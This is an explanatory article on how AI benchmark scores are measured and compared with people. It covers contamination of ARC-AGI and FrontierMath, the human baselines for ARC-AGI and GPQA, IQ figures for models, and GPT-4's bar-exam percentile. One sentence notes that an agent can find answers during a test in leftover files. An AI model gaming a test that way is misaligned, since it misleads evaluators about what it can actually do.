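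For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the range of scores on the new versions. Without contamination, one might expect this for about half of the models. But all 25 were tested on the same 100 original problems, so if the numbers in those problems happened to be slightly easier to work with, most models would score higher on them even without contamination. For GPT-4o, the difference between scores on the original and new versions was negligible.

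Mirzadeh and colleagues also added to each problem a clause that seemed relevant but had no effect on the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. This is a different test, because the model now has to recognise and ignore irrelevant information. A drop in accuracy might reveal a weakness in reasoning, but it isn't evidence that the model had seen the original problem.

These results describe models from 2024, but newer models also do worse on altered items. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as a set of 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. The MaxxBench benchmark changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks. In tests for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may come from overfitting to familiar tasks,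 but changed requirements can also make a task harder. Testing human programmers on both versions could help show how much of the drop comes from added difficulty.

### Public and private puzzles in ARC-AGI

Private questions protect against exact copies in the training data, but Angulo and colleagues point out that a model can still gain an advantage in other ways. For example, someone may write a private medical test from published case reports that the model has read, or the model may have practised on thousands of questions in the same format. An agent can also find answers during the test, such as in leftover files.

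In 2024, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compared scores on the public and semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

| System | Public | Semi-private | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's program, using GPT-4o | 42% | 43% | −1 |
| icecuber, winner of a 2020 competition | 39% | 17% | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 |

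Four of the five systems did better on the public puzzles, whose solutions are on GitHub. But icecuber, which had by far the largest drop, is a hand-written program that searches through combinations of grid operations, not a language model, so it can't have memorised solutions from the web. Its author may have designed it around the public puzzles, or those puzzles may just be easier. Greenblatt's program had GPT-4o write and improve many small programs for each puzzle. If GPT-4o had memorised the public solutions, this system should also have done better on the public puzzles, but it did equally well on both sets.

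The smaller gaps could also be due to chance. With 400 public and 100 semi-private puzzles, as in ARC Prize's later tests of o3, the 95% interval for Claude 3.5's difference is 7 ± 8 points. ARC Prize listed small samples, contamination, overfitting and uneven difficulty as possible causes, and said it didn't know which was responsible.

### OpenAI's training on ARC puzzles

The o3 preview that drew wide attention in December 2024 was trained on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had used 75% of the public training set, or about 300 of 400 puzzles. In April 2025, however, ARC Prize wrote that the training had included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". If this broader wording is right, the preview may also have been trained on some of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, and its scores on those would mean little. The headline scores came from the semi-private puzzles, which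 neither description seems to include.

Defenders of the result note that the training set exists for models to train on. Chollet and colleagues say its puzzles are meant to show the format and teach the basic notions the test requires. Each puzzle has its own rule, so knowing the rules of 300 puzzles doesn't provide the answer to the next one. OpenAI staff also said that the puzzles made up a tiny part of o3's training data.

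Critics objected mainly to the comparisons people drew from the score. *ARC AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that comparing o3's score with those of other models requires a caveat, because the others had not had this training. It added that o3 had not decided to practise by itself, and that a truly general system would not need people to prepare it for each new kind of puzzle. A reply pointed out that progress in machine learning usually combines new data with new methods. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, the cognitive scientist Marcus complained that outside scientists had not yet examined the model, so nobody could say exactly what the advance was.

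Both sides have a point, because they are judging different claims. The score is fair evidence that o3 could solve new ARC puzzles after practice, but poor evidence of how much better it reasoned than models without the same practice or people seeing the format for the first time. To measure the effect of the training, someone would have to test two versions of the model that differed only in whether they had trained on ARC puzzles. ARC Prize said in 2024 that it had not tested a version without that training. The released o3 scored lower, but that difference can't be used to measure the effect, because the model differed from the preview in several other ways too.

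By the end of 2025, ARC Prize suspected that models in general had become familiar with its format. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the testers noticed that its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the colours ARC uses for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC. Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained many ARC puzzles.

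They call the resulting problem knowledge-dependent overfitting. A reasoning model that has practised on many public puzzles can do well on private ones it has never seen, if the two sets are similar enough. The colour codes show that Gemini recognised the format, but not that it knew any solutions. Chollet and colleagues think this familiarity helps models, but say they can't measure by how much or tell whether developers intended it. Keeping a test set private doesn't prevent this familiarity, which was one reason ARC Prize developed a new format for ARC-AGI-3.

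### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The FrontierMath dispute was about a developer's access to unpublished problems. Shortly after OpenAI announced o3's record score in December 2024, the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the company's role. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed only Epoch AI would use them.

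Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI held back. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, especially with the mathematicians. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. One commenter urged Epoch AI to get this in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse.

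OpenAI has denied using the problems to guide the development of o3, and there is no public evidence that it trained on them. Epoch AI later measured a score of about 10% for the released o3. A model that had memorised most of the solutions would probably have scored much higher, although the released model was not the one tested in December. But even without training on the problems, a company with access to them could test several versions of a model and release the one that does best, and that version's score would be somewhat too high.

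The held-back problems allow a direct check, but with only 50 of them, it can detect only a large effect. If a model scored 25% on the 250 problems that OpenAI could see and 15% on the other 50, the 95% interval for the difference would be 10 ± 11 points, so even a gap that large could be due to chance.

### Separating exposure from difficulty

A gap between public and private scores can come from exposure, from differences in difficulty, or from both. To separate them, testers need a reference group that can't have seen either set, such as people new to the test or models from before its publication. They can then subtract the reference group's gap from the model's:

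estimated effect of exposure = (model's public score − model's private score) − (reference group's public score − reference group's private score)

If Model X scores 85% on public puzzles and 75% on private ones, its gap is 10 points. If people new to the test score 80% and 73%, difficulty seems to account for 7 of those points, which leaves 3 to be explained by the model's earlier exposure to the public puzzles. GSM1k used both people and older models as reference groups. The method assumes that whatever makes a question harder for the reference group also makes it harder for the model, which isn't always true.

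A cleaner design is to write all the items first, then publish a random half. The two halves will then be equally hard on average, for models as well as for people. If a model later does much better on the published half, exposure is the most likely reason. The sets still have to be large, because with 120 items in each and scores of around 85%, a gap of less than about 9 points could plausibly be due to chance.

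Familiarity with the format raises the scores on both sets, so neither design detects it. In the MuSR experiment, most of the gain from training on variants also appeared on items that the variants didn't cover. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field next to the first. If a new model improves greatly on one and not at all on the other, the gain may come more from familiarity with the test than from improved skill.

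## Which people does "better than most humans" refer to?

People who are new to a benchmark can show how hard its items are. Developers and journalists also use these people's results as a human baseline to compare with a model's score. One study can produce several baselines because there are several ways to count the same attempts.

### Six human scores for ARC-AGI-2

Between November 2024 and May 2025, ARC Prize tested 407 members of the public on candidate puzzles for ARC-AGI-2. Up to 34 people at a time worked on separate computers in a conference room, mostly in San Diego. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, they received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 answer grids. A puzzle could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had solved at least one of its answer grids within two tries.

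At least six figures for human performance on ARC-AGI-2 are in circulation:

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of puzzles that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Success rate on each puzzle, averaged over the puzzles |
| 66% | Share of all attempts at answer grids that succeeded, without the rejected puzzles |
| 62% | The same share with the rejected puzzles included |
| 60% | Average on the semi-private puzzles, as published at the launch |
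| About 53% | An outside estimate for the semi-private puzzles |

The 100% is a pooled result, not any one person's score. At most ten people tried each puzzle, and a session covered about 26 answer grids on average, so a person would have needed several sessions to get through all 120 semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize also guaranteed the figure by dropping every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. Some very hard puzzles will pass such a filter by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, there is a 26% chance that at least two will solve it.

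The 75% and the 66% differ in how they weight the attempts. Suppose two people try Puzzle A and both solve it, while ten people try Puzzle B and four solve it. The success rates for the two puzzles are 100% and 40%, which average 70%, but only six of the twelve attempts (50%) succeeded. Both figures may include the public training set, where ARC Prize put the puzzles that most people solved easily. If so, they overstate how well people do on the test sets.

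The 60% comes from the launch announcement by ARC Prize (2025), which says in a footnote that the figure is for the semi-private puzzles with two tries. The benchmark's code repository, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, gives 66% for the public evaluation puzzles. The two figures are hard to reconcile because ARC Prize sorted the puzzles so that average human accuracy would differ by no more than one percentage point between the test sets. The announcement came out in March 2025, before testing ended, so the 60% may be based on fewer people.

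The lowest estimate of the average human score comes from a chart in which about 4.8 people on average solved each puzzle in the semi-private set. The web summary of *ARC-AGI-2* says that about nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and 4.8 out of 9 is 53%. But the published totals are 13,405 attempts at 1,848 answer grids, or only about 7.3 attempts per grid, and 4.8 out of 7.3 is 66%. The 53% is therefore probably too low, and an average between 60% and 66% fits those totals better.

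A model that scores 70% on the semi-private puzzles is below two of the six figures and above the other four. A real system was in this position in February 2026. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports a score of 72.9%, the highest on the official leaderboard at the time. The paper compares this score with a human panel at 100% and concludes that the benchmark still has substantial headroom. Saying that the system had outscored the average human tester would have been just as accurate. The paper also explains the 100% as "At least two humans out of ~400 solved it", which could lead readers to think that 400 people had tried every puzzle.

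None of the six figures shows what share of people scored below 70%. Accuracy varied considerably from person to person, and people worked on different puzzles. Finding that share would require adjusting the individual results, which ARC Prize has released, for the difficulty of the puzzles each person saw.

### Two testers and 1,729 online workers

The human scores for ARC-AGI-1 are even further apart. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles, and together they solved every puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report these scores without identifying the two people, who were probably not typical, since *ARC-AGI-2* associates scores above 97% with people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution".

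LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested 1,729 workers from Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk on the public puzzles. Most of the workers received five random puzzles, and they had three tries at each. The researchers calculated the average score after each try:

| | Training puzzles | Evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average after one try | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average after two tries | 72.6% | 60.2% |
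| Average after three tries | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved by at least one worker within three tries | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The last two rows come from the same answers. On average, ten to twelve people tried each puzzle, and at least one of them nearly always solved it. Their answers could therefore support a human baseline of either 64% or 99% on the evaluation puzzles.

The averages are also uncertain because many workers dropped out, including 242 of the 946 who started on the evaluation puzzles. The average after three tries would have been 55.9% if those 242 had failed all their remaining puzzles, and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

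ARC Prize included the 64.2% in its launch table for ARC-AGI-2, under a note that all scores allow two tries. But the workers averaged 64.2% after three tries and 60.2% after two, the number allowed for models.

The December 2024 preview of o3 scored 75.7% and 87.5% on the semi-private puzzles, far above the workers' average but below both individual testers. *ARC-AGI-2* describes the preview as "surpassing the nominal human baseline", which can only refer to something like the workers' average.

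LeGris and colleagues also reported part of the distribution of individual scores, which most studies leave out but which is needed to support claims about "most people". On the evaluation puzzles, 33.8% of the workers solved everything they tried, and 16.7% solved nothing. Anyone who missed at least one of five puzzles scored 80% or less. A model with 85% would therefore score higher than 66.2% of the workers, so "more than most people" would be true. A model with 99% would beat the same workers, because no one can score between 80% and 100% on five puzzles. Luck also affects these scores a lot. A worker with an 80% chance of solving each puzzle would get all five right about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%).

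### How often people finished the ARC-AGI-3 games

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco without mentioning AI. ARC Prize reports 458 participants, while *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 414 candidate games. A session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for each game finished. Participants had one attempt at each game but could restart the current level. The testers prompted them to stop after 20 minutes, and the attempt ended after 30. On average, participants got through about nine games.

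ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the 135 games in the benchmark. As with ARC-AGI-2, this means at least two people finished each game. If a game didn't meet this standard, ARC Prize sent it back to its developer for changes or left it out.

The published results for the 25 public games show how often people succeeded:

| Game | Attempts | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
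| tu93 (the maze with guards) | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

Averaging the success rates of the 25 games gives 45%. This method reduces the weight of lp85, which accounts for 54 of the attempts. Only six of the games had more than half of their players reach the end. The success rate on the private games may be even lower, since *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as significantly harder for both people and AI.

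A benchmark can report that humans can solve 100% of its games even if only 42% of individual attempts succeed. If ten people each have a 42% chance of finishing a game, at least two of them will finish it 96% of the time. Counting a game as solvable when at least two people finish it resembles pass@k. A reader who compares a model's score with "humans can solve 100%" is comparing one player with the combined successes of about ten.

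ARC Prize set human performance at 100% by definition and did not report how the average person scored, as the pseudonymous writer momom2 pointed out. The writer also called the contrast between 100% for people and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking". That term usually means trying many analyses and publishing only the one that gives the desired result, and nothing suggests that ARC Prize did this.

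OpenAI later estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%. This is a little higher than the share of games people finished, which makes sense because the scoring formula gives credit for completed levels even in unfinished games. Many players who failed got far. In bp35, the ten best players all completed at least six of the nine levels. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure because it published the estimate next to its own model's results, but the completion rates make 48% plausible.

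GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's harness, far below 100% but only about ten points below the estimated human average.

### Astra and the median finisher

ARC Prize scores models against another human baseline, the median number of actions taken by the people who completed each level. Suppose ten people start a level and four complete it, in 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions. The baseline is 50, the higher of the two middle values. A model that completes the level in 45 actions does better than eight of the ten people: the two who took 50 and 60 actions, and the six who never finished.

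A model that beats this baseline has therefore done better than at least half of the players on that level, and often better than a large majority. The share of players it beats is largest on the last levels of hard games. For example, only two of the 14 players completed the final level of bp35, and the baseline is the slower player's result.

ARC Prize made this comparison for GPT-6 Astra at max effort with the Provider Adapter harness. Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The claim that Astra did better than most of the people tested is well founded for these games and this measure. The result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games.

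Scoring by the number of moves favours a player who thinks for a long time before each one, as models can. ARC Prize gave people 90 minutes to play as many games as they could, and paid them for finishing games but not for using fewer moves. They could often try a move more quickly than they could work out what it would do. People who earned a bonus for every move they saved might have set a harder baseline.

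Astra's run at max effort cost about $315 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize puts the cost of its human testers at roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

Press reports can make a baseline sound more ordinary than it is. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, The Decoder ran a headline about a $2 million prize for any AI that "matches untrained humans". The players were untrained, but the baseline for each level at the time was the second-best result among about ten people.

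### How the test conditions change a human score

A third study used the public ARC-AGI-3 games under different conditions. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to say what they were thinking while they played, and published 144 successful runs by 64 participants. The table compares the conditions with those of the larger studies:

| Study | Participants | Pay | Time | Tries |
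|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, online | 1,729 online workers | $10, with a possible $1 bonus | No limit per puzzle | Three per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2, in person | 407 members of the public | $115–150, plus $5 per solved puzzle | 90 minutes in total | Two per answer grid |
| ARC-AGI-3, in person | 458 members of the public | About $130, plus $5 per finished game | 90 minutes in total, up to 30 per game | One per game |
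| ARC-AGI-3, thinking aloud | 64 online participants who had passed a practice game | Payment that rose with the time spent | Up to 60 minutes per game | Not a measured condition |

With two tries, people averaged 60.2% on the evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, although ARC Prize had designed the newer puzzles to be harder. The people who took the newer test were paid better, rewarded for each solution and supervised in person, which may have made up for the added difficulty. Giving both sets to the same people under the same conditions would show whether it did.

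The solving times are also hard to compare. *ARC-AGI-3* states that people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. But LeGris and colleagues measured an average of 6 minutes and 39 seconds per try on ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles, while *ARC-AGI-2* reports an average of 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2.

A bonus for each solution can also encourage people to skip hard items when time is short. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a few participants rushed through the games and abandoned hard ones to try more easy ones. ARC Prize excluded their sessions and thought they had misunderstood the bonus, although skipping hard games is a reasonable way to earn more of it.

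How skipped puzzles affect the human average depends on what counts as an attempt. The ARC-AGI-2 study counted looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping it soon after that counted as a failure and lowered the average. The ARC-AGI-3 study required more than 30 actions, so quick skips didn't affect the average.

Many people also gave up before they had to. Half of the unsuccessful attempts at ARC-AGI-3 games lasted less than 5.9 minutes, ending well before the 20-minute prompt. Some of these players might have finished with more patience or a larger reward, so the 42% completion rate may underestimate how many people could finish.

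Liu and colleagues allowed an hour per game and told participants that detailed explanations mattered more than speed. These conditions should help people finish, but the published runs can't be used to measure by how much, because they are all successes. Participants also had to beat a practice game within ten minutes before they could start, which removed some of the weaker players and gave the rest experience with the format.

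ARC Prize counts only a person's first run at a game because practice gives players an advantage. It had a lot of data from people who played early versions on its website, but didn't use it for the human baseline because some players might have tried a game anonymously before logging in. Training on similar games could give a model the same kind of advantage.

People and models also had different memory aids. Models could refer to written notes and people could not, but people kept their reasoning in mind from one move to the next, while models lose theirs under the Standard harness.

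People who register for a paid test and turn up may differ from the rest of the population. For ARC-AGI-2, only 70% of those who registered came. ARC Prize found no clear relationship between participants' scores and their occupation, technical experience or mathematical background, so the mix of professions probably had little effect on the average. But a survey of participants can't show how people who didn't take part would have scored.

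### Experts and non-experts on GPQA

The choice of people has an even larger effect on tests of specialist knowledge. GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, including the 198 that make up GPQA-Diamond. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises its human baselines. Experts who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% without the questions they later judged flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could search the web and spent an average of over half an hour on each question.

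A headline could truthfully describe a model that scores 50% on this test as better than skilled humans or as worse than experts. Neither group represents most people, who would presumably score close to 25%.

The 65% also combines the scores of specialists from different fields, each answering questions from their own. If the test drew equally on three fields, a physicist who scored 65% in physics and 34% in the other two would get about 44% overall. A model that scored 65% would therefore match the three kinds of specialist combined, and would score well above a typical specialist taking the whole test alone.

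Most developers report results on GPQA-Diamond, which contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection raises the expert score and lowers the non-expert score, even if the people are the same. The experts' 65% on the full set is therefore too low a baseline to compare with a model's Diamond score.

### Why testers use solvers and experts

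ARC Prize has good reasons to report whether people can solve its items at all. It looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and a model's failure means little if nobody could have found the answer. When two people independently get every cell of a grid right, they have almost certainly discovered the rule. For the games, ARC Prize also required that random play complete a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. Checking whether people could solve each puzzle would have exposed the River Crossing puzzles in Apple's study that had no solution.

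A puzzle can have more than one reasonable answer even if two people solved it. ARC Prize acknowledges that some puzzles are ambiguous by design, which is one reason it allows two tries. If a puzzle had three equally good answers and the solution file contained only one, a perfect solver with two tries would get it right only two times out of three. Some of the gap between the human average and 100% may therefore come from ambiguity in the puzzles.

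A baseline of solvers is also a more useful target than the average volunteer's score for researchers looking for weaknesses in AI. An AI that fails a third of the puzzles may beat the average volunteer, but it still can't solve puzzles that some untrained people can solve in a few minutes.

Expert baselines help people decide whether to rely on a model for specialist work. A laboratory that wants help with chemistry needs to know how the model compares with chemists, and gains little from a comparison with the general public. The result still depends on which chemists took the test, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them.

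## Can a model be given an IQ or an exam percentile?

A percentage describes a model's result on one set of questions. Headlines about AI often use an IQ or a percentile because these compare that result with the results of people who took the same test.

### From right answers to an IQ

The makers of an intelligence test first give it to a norming sample, a group of people chosen to represent a population, with fixed instructions and a fixed time limit. They work out the group's average number of right answers and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the results spread. Anyone who takes the test later gets a score relative to that group:

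IQ = 100 + 15z

Here *z* is the distance of the person's score from the sample's average, in standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, an IQ of 130 (*z* = 2) is higher than about 98% of the sample, and an IQ of 85 is higher than about 16%.

Suppose the people in the sample average 18 right answers out of 35, with a standard deviation of 5. Someone with 25 right answers is 1.4 standard deviations above the average and gets an IQ of 121, at the 92nd percentile. One more right answer adds 3 IQ points. If the sample were university students who averaged 22 with the same standard deviation, 25 right answers would give an IQ of 109, at the 73rd percentile.

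Without a norming sample, a test can only rank its takers against one another. Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* describes a survey in which 3,700 people took cognitive tests. Their results alone could not establish which score corresponded to an IQ of 100, so the survey's author estimated it from the participants' education. The article also converts scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, into IQs. An updated conversion table lowered the average IQ for LessWrong readers from 140 to 132 using the same SAT scores.

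Very high IQs are hard to measure even in people. On the bell curve, only about one person in 2,300 has an IQ of 150 or more, so a norming sample of 1,000 would probably include nobody at that level.

### IQ claims for language models

Many of the IQs that news stories give for AI models come from TrackingAI, Maxim Lott's website. Its best-known figures come from the online test of Mensa Norway, the national branch of a society for people with IQs in the top 2%. The test has a 25-minute time limit and consists of 35 visual puzzles much like Raven's matrices, each with six possible answers. Each right answer earns one point, and there is no penalty for wrong answers. The test gives IQs only between 85 and 145.

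Mensa Norway's *IQ testing* states that its practice test is not an authorised test but gives a good indication of a person's IQ. Mensa International's *Mensa IQ Challenge*, which uses that test, is "for entertainment purposes only" and gives no score below 100. Its introduction warns that people commonly get different scores when they take the same test twice.

Lott explained the original method in *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024). When GPT-4 was given the puzzles as pictures, it did too badly to get a score. Its answers showed that it sometimes misread the picture but reasoned correctly, so Lott described every puzzle in words, precisely enough that a smart blind person could draw it. GPT-4 then averaged 13 right answers over two runs, which gives an IQ of 85.

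The test has no scores below 85, so Lott extended the scale downwards by 3 IQ points per question. Guessing among six options gets 35/6 ≈ 5.8 of the 35 questions right on average. That is about 7.2 fewer than the 13 needed for a score of 85, which gives an "IQ" of 63.5. Lott pointed out that an AI can expect this score just by picking a letter for each question.

Describing the puzzles in words separates reasoning from vision, but it changes the task. In a matrix with one, two and three circles in the top row, a person looking at the picture has to notice that the number of circles matters. In a description that begins "one circle, two circles, three circles", the circles are already counted. Other puzzles may become harder, because a complicated figure takes many words to describe. The test's IQ scale is based on people who looked at pictures. In a journal study of commercial and open models,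 reported by PsyPost, results on traditional IQ tests also varied widely with the format of the questions.

Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) charts TrackingAI's results from June 2025. The ten highest-scoring models all received the puzzles as text, while models that read the images ranked lower. By 2026, the best models had largely closed this gap.

TrackingAI also has a second test, which Lott wrote and has kept offline so that models can't have seen it in training. The table shows some of the published results, with the percentile that each IQ would have on a bell curve:

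| Model | Date | Test | IQ | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2024 | Mensa Norway, in words | 85 | 16th |
| o3 | April 2025 | Mensa Norway | 136 | 99th |
| o3 | April 2025 | Unpublished | 116 | 86th |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | April 2026 | Mensa Norway | 150 | 99.96th |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | July 2026 | Unpublished | 136 | 99th |
| Claude 5 Fable | July 2026 | Unpublished | 130 | 98th |

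CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3 scored 20 points lower on an unpublished test than on the public Mensa Norway test. o3 may have seen the public puzzles before, or the same IQ score may be harder to reach on the unpublished test.

CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* describes the model's score of 150 as higher than that of 99.96% of people, but the highest score the Mensa Norway test can give is 145. TrackingAI must have extended the scale upwards or used a different conversion. In the same month, Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) put the image-reading version of GPT-5.4 Pro at 145, level with xAI's Grok-4.20. Because both had the maximum score, the test could not show which was better.

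The July results are the newest in the table. The Taiwanese news report *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (ETtoday, 2026) says that GPT-5.6 was the first model to pass 130 on the unpublished test, and that it and its image-reading version both scored 136. Claude 4.8 Opus and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna Max scored between 117 and 123. Models had already passed 140 on the public test, according to *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (凤凰网, 2026).

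Both headlines state that GPT-5.6 is smarter than 99% of people. That is the right percentile for an IQ of 136, but the claim assumes that a representative sample of people took the unpublished test, and ETtoday gives no details of such a sample. If the test's scores were ten points too high, the model's IQ would be 126, which is the 96th percentile. The models' ranking would stay the same, because the error would affect them all equally.

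### How precise these IQs are

If 13 right answers on the Mensa Norway test give an IQ of 85 and all 35 give 145, each additional right answer adds an average of 2.7 IQ points. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that OpenAI's o1 got 25 right in 2024, which would be an IQ of about 118. The simple standard error for 25 out of 35 is 2.7 answers, or 7 IQ points, so the 95% interval runs from about 103 to 132, or from the 59th to the 98th percentile. The true interval is probably somewhat narrower, because the test mixes easy and hard puzzles.

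According to TAO Daily, TrackingAI's published scores are rolling averages over recent runs, seven of them for o3. As with other benchmarks, averaging the runs doesn't make up for the small number of puzzles. It also differs from human testing, where a person normally gets a score from a single sitting.

### An IQ without an IQ test

AI IQ, a website that attracted attention in May 2026, calculates IQs from ordinary AI benchmarks. According to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here*, it sorts 12 benchmarks into abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning, converts each score into an implied IQ, and averages the four categories. The abstract category consists of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale* reports that the site's founder, Shea, designed the conversion curves, and that benchmarks considered easy to manipulate have a lower maximum IQ. GPT-5.5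 led that ranking with an IQ in the mid-130s.

A conversion curve of this kind is based on a judgement of how hard a benchmark would be for people, not on measurements from a norming sample. For some benchmarks, even a sample of the public would be little help. Most people would presumably solve no FrontierMath problems, so their scores would have too little spread to calculate a useful *z*.

Averaging the four categories causes a separate problem, which would make the scores too low. People who do very well on one test tend to do less well on the next, so being far above average on four different tests is rarer than being equally far above average on one. Suppose someone scores 135 on each of four tests, and the correlation between any two tests is 0.5. The average of the four *z* values has a standard deviation of only √((1 + 3 × 0.5)/4) = 0.79 in the population. The person's average *z*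 of 2.33 is therefore 2.95 of these standard deviations above the mean, which makes the combined IQ 144 rather than 135.

Established IQ tests also combine several kinds of task, while the Mensa Norway test has only one kind of puzzle. In the third edition of the Wechsler test for adults, for example, the full IQ comes from six verbal and five nonverbal subtests, according to Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*.

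### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Percentiles on professional exams avoid some of these problems, because thousands of people take the exams under controlled conditions. But the model still has to be compared with the right group of people. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had placed "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take to become lawyers. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported that GPT-4 had scored 297 on the questions of the July 2022 exam, well above Arizona's high passing threshold of 273.

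Exam authorities don't release results as percentiles, so someone had to infer GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking. The ABA Journal attributed the figure to Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, the law professors who studied GPT-4's answers. Fast Company Middle East reports that their paper gave no percentile and that Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, suspected OpenAI had calculated it itself.

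Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the figure to people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many people who sit in February have failed in July and are trying again, and they score much lower than test-takers in general. The table shows how the percentile changes with the comparison group, using the figures for July from Tech Brew (2024) and those for first-time takers from The Tech Tribune's *MIT*:

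| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February takers | About 90th | – |
| July takers | 69th | About 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 42nd |

Other reports round the July figure to the 68th percentile. GPT-4's score is 297 in every row, so the drop from the 90th percentile to the 62nd comes entirely from changing which test-takers it is compared with.

The percentile falls again if the group contains only people who passed. Suppose 30 of 100 first-time takers fail. A test-taker at the 62nd percentile beats all 30, but only 32 of the 70 who pass, or 46%. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez recommends first-time takers as the most accurate comparison, or people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with lawyers.

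The essay marking is a separate source of error that affects the 297 itself. Nobody marked GPT-4's essays together with those of the real candidates, since the exam had taken place months earlier. Every percentile in the table is too high if the markers were more generous than the official ones, and too low if they were stricter. GPT-4 would still have passed in Arizona unless its total was more than 24 points too high. The essays were also its weaker part, so to reach the 69th percentile overall it must have done considerably better on the multiple-choice questions, which need no judgement to mark.

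According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected Martínez's lower estimate. The two sides disagree only about the percentile. Both accept that the score was high enough to pass, which is what matters for a law graduate.

### Does the same score mean the same thing?

Suppose a model and a person take the same test under the same conditions and both get 20 answers right. We can conclude that they have the same ability only if the test has what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model of equal ability have the same chance of answering each item correctly.

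An invented example shows what can go wrong. A test has two kinds of puzzle. One kind has rules with many steps, which strain a person's memory, and the other requires an eye for small visual differences. A person solves 30% of the memory puzzles and 70% of the visual ones, while a model solves 90% and 10%:

| Test of 35 puzzles | Person's right answers | Model's right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 memory puzzles and 15 visual ones | 16.5 | 19.5 |
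| 15 memory puzzles and 20 visual ones | 18.5 | 15.5 |

Each answer is worth 2.7 IQ points, so the model is 8 points ahead on the first test and 8 behind on the second. The mix of puzzles matters less for people, as long as those who are good at one kind tend to be good at the other.

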